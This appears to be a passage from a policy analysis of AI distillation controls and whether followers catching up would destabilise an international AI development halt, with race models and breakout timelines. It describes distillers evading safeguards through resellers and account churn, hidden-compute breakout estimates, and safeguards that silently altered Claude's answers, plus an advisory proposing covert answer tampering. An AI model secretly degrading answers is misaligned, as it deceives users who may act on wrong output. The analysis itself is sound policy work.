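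The bill had still not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. Hansen also wanted the government to put the accused companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American exporters need a licence to supply. The government had taken no such action over distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A second, milder bill followed on October 22. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it would have the federal standards agency, NIST, write guidance for companies on countering distillation.

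So far, the companies have done most of the work of limiting access. Zhou notes that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested that good technical defences could make government action less urgent.

### Measured effects

Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that the company's new methods have reduced the amount of data distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent, measured in reasoning tokens extracted. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the number of tokens as "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

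In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 许 describes three layers of defence. The first protects hidden reasoning, as described above. The second is a classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning and wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests. The third penalises repeated attempts. Anthropic lowers the usage limits of accounts that keep trying, and since September 24 it has charged for blocked requests. It has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack.

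These figures probably overstate the effect on followers. Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects, so the total omits undetected distillers. The figures also cover reasoning, and a follower can still train on answers.

Anthropic compared a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 with one trained on summaries of that reasoning. The first solved 80.4 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and the second solved 71.8 percent. Using summaries raised the failure rate by nearly half, from 19.6 to 28.2 percent, but the second student was still a capable programmer. Without the student's score before training, these results don't show how much of its ability came from Claude in either case.

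It is too early to see any effect on Chinese models' lag. Models released this autumn could have learned from text their developers collected months earlier, and export controls on chips could also explain a wider gap.

### Whether controls could hold through a long halt

A halt would give followers much more time to collect text. Suppose that before the new controls, a follower could collect 100 billion tokens in three months. The table shows how long the same collection would take under the controls, and how long it would take to collect a dataset about the size of the one used to train the models distilled from R1.

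| Text wanted | Before the controls | 90 percent reduction | 99 percent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens | 4 days | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| 100 billion tokens | 3 months | 2.5 years | 25 years |

At the current pace of AI development, spending two and a half years collecting a teacher's outputs would be pointless, because the teacher would be obsolete long before the end. During a halt, the teacher would still be a frontier model, so even the stricter controls would not stop a patient follower from collecting the smaller set, which was enough to improve R1's students greatly.

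Followers could also use text that others had collected. ClawBeat reports that some of the accused developers bought records of users' conversations with Claude from resellers. Anthropic has made records from its newest models less useful by preventing unrelated accounts from having Claude read the encrypted reasoning in them. But the answers are still ordinary text that anyone can copy. If the teacher model doesn't change during the halt, developers can keep training students on one good collection until the halt ends.

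This means that the controls have to hold everywhere, all the time. Suppose n companies sell access to frontier models and each has a probability p of getting through a year without losing a useful collection. If their failures are independent, the probability that none of them fails in y years is

P = p^(n × y)

With four companies, the probability of five years without a failure is 12 percent if p = 0.9 and 82 percent if p = 0.99. Real failures are not independent, because a distiller blocked by one company will look for another that is easier to use. Anthropic acknowledges this and has asked other developers and the cloud platforms to adopt similar defences.

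A halt would also help the defenders in some ways. Companies now release models in a hurry, and each one gives distillers a new target, as MiniMax's quick switch showed. During a halt, a company could spend years closing the gaps in one model's defenses. It could also be choosier about customers, because it would not have to sell a new model widely to recover the cost of training it. The coalition could require every provider to use the same controls, which would solve the problem of the weakest provider better than voluntary appeals.

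On the other hand, a company that cannot improve its model may care more about each sale, including sales to distillers, especially as open-weight rivals catch up. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by turning distillers away, and that the industry's incentives often favour doing nothing.

Even perfect controls would protect only the closed models' lead over the best open-weight models, which anyone can use as teachers. By Epoch AI's measure, that lead was about four months of progress in May 2026. Current controls might preserve much of it during a halt of a year or two. The halt in the MIRI draft could last decades, and a useful collection of the closed models' outputs would almost certainly leak in that time.

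### The costs of restriction

Stricter controls also affect customers who are not distilling. Software that shortens long conversations or changes tools partway through can now get errors from Claude. Its developers have to rewrite it or let Claude continue without its earlier reasoning, which can significantly increase the number of tokens they pay for.

Even an accurate classifier blocks many legitimate requests when real attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attempt to extract reasoning, and the classifier catches 90 percent of these and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the others. Out of a million requests, it would block 900 extraction attempts and 999 legitimate requests. More than half of the blocked requests would be legitimate, and the customers who sent them would still have to pay for them.

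The companies could reduce the harm by telling users when a safeguard has changed an answer, but this also helps distillers test the safeguard. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, some of the model's safeguards against helping people develop rival models worked without the user's knowledge. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that invisible safeguards could be targeted more narrowly and produced very few false positives. But researchers could not tell whether they were getting Fable 5's real answer, and Anthropic apologised within days. According to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic makes Claude Fable guardrails visible* (2026), Anthropic now sends suspected distillation requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and shows users when it does so.

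Three months later, the US agencies recommended something close to what Anthropic had abandoned. Their advisory suggests that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. This could spoil a student model's training data more effectively than an open refusal, since the distiller would not know which answers to discard. But a company cannot inform researchers it has mistaken for distillers. A doctor or engineer who accidentally triggered the filter could act on a wrong answer.

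Restrictive laws could affect even more people. In *How to fix the AI model theft bill* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation supports the aim of the bill in Congress and doubts that existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets can deal with extraction on this scale. But it warns that the bill could discourage legitimate research. 何 (2026) details the objections in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*. The bill's definition of model extraction depends heavily on breach of a company's terms of service, which differ between companies and can change at any time. A company could therefore help decide who faces federal sanctions by rewriting its terms. The public list of offenders might also rest on companies' accusations without independent evidence. Critics want the law to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, to require a public summary of the evidence in each case,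 and to explicitly protect open-source development and safety research.

That narrower definition makes sense for a law against theft but would not be enough for a halt. A follower that buys 100,000 answers under its own name commits no fraud, yet its student model learns as much from them as from answers obtained by fraud. To prevent followers from catching up, the coalition would also have to restrict honest distillation, including much ordinary research.

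A provision in the Senate's draft defence budget law, as Zhou describes it, would bar the Defense Department from using models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies, along with any model substantially derived from them, including by distillation. Read broadly, the provision might also exclude Nvidia's American Nemotron models, which, as Lambert points out, learned largely from Chinese open-weight models. Small developers and universities would suffer more than Nvidia, because they have less money to replace the data they get from Chinese models.

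The most lasting harm from limiting access would be concentration of power. At present, a company that overcharges for its model or refuses customers it dislikes risks losing business to rivals that are only months behind. During a halt, nobody could legally train an equal model from scratch, and if access controls also prevented distillation, the owners of the strongest models would face no such competition. They would decide which businesses, researchers and governments got the best AI, subject only to their own governments' demands. A coalition could require them to serve everyone who passes the same checks, at a regulated price, but that would also give more followers access. The AI Futures Project's Plan A accepts that drawback so that no single project dominates.

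### Access as a reason to join

Restricting access could also help a coalition recruit members. Scher and colleagues note that states outside the agreement could be denied access to the members' AI. Since the draft would leave existing models in use, members could offer access to those models without training new ones.

Denying access to the strongest models would hurt ordinary users in a state that stayed out more than it would hurt the state's AI developers. The Chinese companies collected millions of answers from Claude even though Anthropic did not sell them access. A developer can build a dataset through resellers whose accounts keep disappearing, because it needs each answer only once. A hospital system or a bank needs the model to work every day and could hardly depend on those resellers. Denying access would give a government an economic reason to join, but it would not reliably stop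 the country's developers from training student models.

Offering members access to the strongest models is less risky than selling it to outsiders, because the coalition can monitor how members use it. A member's developers would have to report training runs above 10^22 FLOP and show inspectors the training data. A developer in a state outside the agreement could train on the same model outputs at any scale.

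The offer is also worth only as much as the closed models' advantage over what a state can run itself. If a government can download an open-weight model that does nearly everything its ministries and companies need, it gives up little by staying out. The offer would therefore be most valuable at the start of a halt and lose value as student models improved.

Governments would also have to believe that their access would last, and the American order that cut off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 gave them reason to doubt it. A state considering membership would reasonably ask for more than a promise, perhaps a copy of the model in a monitored data centre on its own territory, which the supplier could not shut down on its own. That would make access more reliable, but it would also put the model's weights, not just its answers, within reach of another government.

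## Whether catching up makes a halt less stable

A halt is stable if no member would gain by leaving it, or if the others could stop a member that tried. Catching up affects both conditions, because it changes what each country would gain from a new race and how many countries could train a forbidden model before anyone can respond (breakout).

### Why a shrinking lead might end a halt

Suppose the United States joins a halt when its best models are eight months ahead of China's, and Chinese developers close most of that gap within a year. American officials who doubt that the halt will last then have a reason to leave early, because they would lose most of their lead by waiting a year. This pressure is strongest when everyone expects the halt to end eventually. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A reads the plan as expecting the halt to end.

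Every follower that trains a student close to the frontier adds to the number of people who can advance it. Its engineers have recent experience and a model that can help them write training code. Barnett sees some safety in how few such people there are today, because a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing.

Catching up would also give inspectors more sites to worry about. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, could deal with a few states that refuse inspection, but that the whole system could become unworkable if such states held enough untracked chips. Even members of the agreement may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. These closed sites matter little while a country is far behind the frontier, but it could use them for a breakout once it has caught up.

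### A model of close races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show why close races are dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

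Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected value of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It therefore competes only if

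s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader can keep the runner-up from competing by choosing a safety level of s = Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. With e = 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. If its lead shrinks to 0.1, it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

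Extra teams make this worse because they bring the top two closer together. If n teams have capabilities spread evenly at random between 0 and μ, the average lead is μ/(n + 1). With μ = 0.9 and e = 1, going from two teams to five cuts the average lead from 0.3 to 0.15 and raises the chance of disaster from 70 to 85 percent.

If a halt collapsed after followers had caught up, the resumed race would have more competitors and smaller leads than the race before the halt. Under this model, it would also be more dangerous.

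The model assumes that the first team to finish takes the whole prize, that skimping on safety always saves time, and that the teams are equally hostile to each other. It also assumes that the teams cannot agree to stop, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest such agreements as a way out of the race. They were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Inspections during a halt would give governments much more information about capabilities, but they would also show each government that the others had stopped training. The model doesn't cover this second effect because its teams never stop.

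### Adding a halt to the model

The same model can support the opposite conclusion if the teams can choose to halt. When the race resumes, the leader expects Δ/e and the runner-up expects Δ(1 − e)/e. Suppose keeping the halt is worth 0.5 to each team and e is again 0.5.

| Lead when the race resumes | Leader expects | Runner-up expects | Who prefers the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | runner-up only |
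| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | both |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | both |

A leader that is far ahead would rather race, because it can win while taking most safety precautions. Once its lead shrinks, a race is so dangerous that both sides prefer the halt.

This weakens the argument that a leader will quit early. A country that signed while far ahead must have valued the halt at more than 0.8, and racing later would be worth less to it than racing then. The country might still come to value the halt less, for example after an election. If the new government values it at only 0.5, it will regret the lead its predecessor gave up, but it will have no reason to leave once the remaining lead is below 0.25.

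All of this holds only if governments believe in the danger. A government that trusts its own precautions, or thinks disaster is unlikely even without them, will care mainly about who wins. It may then see a shrinking lead as a reason to hurry.

### A breakout example

Suppose that a model clearly beyond the frontier takes 10^27 FLOP to train with the leader's methods. If a country expels the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s and starts training, the run takes about four months at the speed assumed earlier.

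A country whose methods are a year behind needs more compute to train the same model. If methods improve 3× a year, it needs 3×10^27 FLOP, which takes about 12 months on the same chips. If they improve 10× a year, training would take more than three years if the country started immediately. It could finish in about 16 months total if it spent about the first ten improving its methods.

The table uses the 3× rate. It assumes that the other country notices after a month and starts its own run on an equal number of chips.

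| Who breaks out | Finishes after | Rival finishes after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, with the follower a year behind | 4 months | 13 months | leader first by 9 months |
| Follower, a year behind | 12 months | 5 months | leader first by 7 months |
| Either country, with equal methods | 4 months | 5 months | first to start wins by 1 month |

While the follower is a year behind, only the leader can gain from a breakout. Once their methods are equal, either country can gain from one, but the gain is one month instead of nine. That makes a breakout less attractive, unless a short lead is enough to win everything. The AI Futures Project thinks a gap of a few months could be fatal to the side that is behind. Governments that share this view might find even one month tempting, and would fear that their rival does too.

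The other members also have less time to stop a breakout if the follower has caught up. They have four months to negotiate, impose sanctions or put the data centre out of action, compared with about 12 months if the follower is a year behind.

Distillation alone would not shorten the follower's time this much. Training a student on a frontier model's answers makes it better at solving problems without showing its developers how to pre-train a stronger base model. Their model could match the leader's on most tests, and they could still need close to 12 months for a breakout. The student would help somewhat by assisting with research and producing training data, but the follower would gain more from learning the leader's training methods through its own research, espionage or hired staff.

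The number of chips matters just as much. If a follower could assemble only a ninth of the chips in the example, in line with Parrack's ratio for China and the United States, it would need nearly three years even with the leader's methods.

A secret breakout would be harder still. Sixteen unmonitored H100s would take about 2,000 years to perform 10^27 operations, and a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would take 32 years. But if training methods became ten times more efficient each year for two years, training the same model would take only 10^25 operations, and the hidden cluster could finish in four months. Limits on research would therefore do more than limits on distillation to prevent a secret breakout.

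### Whether followers stop at a safe level

One could argue that catching up is harmless because the teacher doesn't improve during the halt, so its students stop near its level. The members accepted that level as safe when they let people keep using the old models. Catching up would give more countries such models without producing any more dangerous than those already in use.

One problem is that the members accepted these models when a few companies held them. A company that sells access can watch for misuse, block requests and switch the model off. The owner of a student model may do none of this, and can leave the teacher's refusals out of the training data. Suppose each owner has a 1 percent chance per year of letting someone use the model in a serious attack, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such attack in a year is then about 3 percent with three owners and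 39 percent with 50.

The argument is stronger for loss of control than for misuse. Another commenter on Plan A would let people keep using any model already in wide use, arguing that such models probably won't contribute to humans losing control, however anyone combines them. Wide use is some evidence of that, but not evidence about a model its developer never released or about what a student model could do after further training.

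The members may also have set the limit too high. If the old models turned out to be dangerous, catching up would make the mistake much harder to correct. The coalition could order three companies to withdraw their models, but it might not know who owned all the student models.

Followers can also surpass the teacher model if the research ban fails and methods keep improving under a fixed cap. They might not pass the leader, because it could use the same methods. But both would have stronger models than the coalition's members had accepted. To prevent this, the coalition would have to lower the cap repeatedly.

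Catching up might also make trailing countries more willing to join. They would find it hard to accept a treaty that kept them behind for decades, and the chance to draw level would give them something in return for their restraint. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues, however, that a rising and confident China may not believe it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid defeat. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies.

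The AI Futures Project replied that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. If China caught up, it would have less reason to sign, but the United States would have more. So the prospect of parity gives a trailing country a reason to sign only if it expects to stay behind without the agreement.

Catching up may also make the leader less willing to halt, and Scher and colleagues count the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their proposal. The loss could be larger than a comparison of model scores would show. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of staying one or two years behind in models while putting AI into robots, drones and factories faster than the United States does. If both countries had equally good models, the one that used them better would be ahead, and American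 negotiators might fear that would be China.

### Who has stopped

The consequences of catching up depend heavily on who has agreed to the halt.

| Who halts | Who catches up | What they can do next | What the former leader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | rival companies, probably within months | keep training and move ahead | customers, staff and influence over the industry |
| The United States | the nearest Chinese company, in about six months | train at any scale it can afford | the lead in models, though not at first the lead in chips |
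| The United States and China | the next closest developer elsewhere, likely in a couple of years | pass both countries, unless they stop it | their joint lead and much of the reason for their restraint |
| Nearly all states | licensed developers in many countries, over a period of years | use models near the old frontier, but not legally train much stronger ones | its exclusive position, but without a legal rival that can pass it |

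The estimates of six months and a couple of years are from Scher and colleagues. They add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from today's frontier to superintelligence, so a developer that caught up might still be years from building it.

A company that slows down alone achieves little. Anthropic is delaying a large pre-training run by six weeks while its other research continues. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei argues that a company has more influence over its competitors' safety practices when it leads, and that it would lose this influence by stopping alone.

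If one country halts, a follower that catches up threatens the halt directly, because it can keep going and the country that stopped will face strong pressure to start again. Distillation lets the follower catch up sooner.

A halt by both the United States and China lasts longer because other developers are further behind. The two countries also control or influence much of what those developers need, including chips and access to the best closed models. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by both could bring nearly every other state into the agreement, or suppress AI projects in those that refused. If that failed, a developer in a third country could distill from the old American and Chinese models and then train more capable ones.

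Distillation is least likely to end the halt when nearly every state takes part, because a follower can then catch up but cannot legally go much further. This holds at least while the research ban works. The main risks in that case are that a country secretly builds a large data centre or that a member openly leaves.

### Pacing at home or a deal with China

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want to slow down, but they disagree about whether the United States can gain enough time without an agreement with China.

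*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's September essay as saying that companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects. Suppose an American company could build a dangerous system in 24 months and a Chinese company could build it in 33. The American company could spend nine extra months on safety and finish no later than its rival. If the Chinese company saved six months by distilling American models, the American company would have only three extra months for safety.

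Under Amodei's plan, catching up directly reduces the time for safety work, so it makes sense that he wants limits on distillation and chip exports. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that prompt action on both could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, because models are now capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures.

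Amodei has become slightly more open to a halt. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he would consider a temporary one if other major countries joined, but that he still questions whether such an agreement could last.

In reply to Amodei's November essay, Lifland wrote that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He does not believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe, even with AI's help. He supports Amodei's proposal that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successors, but estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months.

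The AI Futures Project would instead have American companies pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. The American government would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, either Plan A or a halt like the one in the MIRI draft. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race, while the government tried to slow China down.

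That opening pause would be a halt by one country. If Scher and colleagues are right, negotiators would have about six months, which is very little time to agree on a treaty with intrusive inspections. As the months passed, the United States would also become more eager for a deal and China less eager. The AI Futures Project's own reply about which side wants a deal implies this.

Other writers think the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei's argument suggests. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose little time overall. He also calculates that if China put half its compute into research and an American company matched that effort, the United States would still have about 17 times as much compute left for running models. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage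 in compute with a lead of one to two years. Mowshowitz agrees that the American advantage is large enough for reasonable precautions, but objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence.

These arguments make a slowdown of a year or two look feasible. They are much weaker if the safety work will take decades, because no estimate of the American lead is that long. Much of the dispute between Amodei and Lifland is therefore about how hard it is to make AI safe, a question that better measurements of China's progress would not settle.

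Bauschard adds that a large lead may itself be dangerous. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*. FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. If so, letting China catch up during a halt could make war less likely. Both this argument and the opposite claim, that a large American lead would deter China, rest on speculation about how Chinese leaders would react.

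Plan A, an international deal, relies on what its designers call mutually assured compute destruction, in which the United States and China could each destroy the other's AI chips but would lose their own. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan doesn't say how the two countries would settle disputes before resorting to this. In the plan's scenario for 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning while they work. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents threaten each other until they agree.

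The critique also gives reasons to doubt that the threat would work as nuclear deterrence does. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can see it. No comparable signal shows that an AI project has become dangerous, and the experts who would have to judge often disagree. A country whose economy depended less on AI could also destroy both sides' chips simply to gain an advantage.

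Catching up would make this threat more balanced in that neither country could expect to win quickly by cheating if their models were equally good. But the threat would be less balanced if one country still relied on AI much more than the other, because that country would have more to lose from the destruction of the chips.

The AI Futures Project replied that even its loose arrangement would be a significant improvement on the present situation, and invited critics to propose better institutions. The MIRI draft is more specific about who decides, but it gives the United States and China each a veto, so a serious disagreement over whether to lower the cap would still end in bargaining between the two governments.

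Covert projects would be a problem under either plan. In the discussion of Plan A, one commenter points out that the American and Chinese governments could probably build secret projects with more compute and knowledge than anyone else. If researchers discovered a far more efficient way to build superintelligence and both governments learned of it, each could use it without the other knowing. The deal would then last only if each government feared the result enough to refrain even when it suspected the other of cheating.
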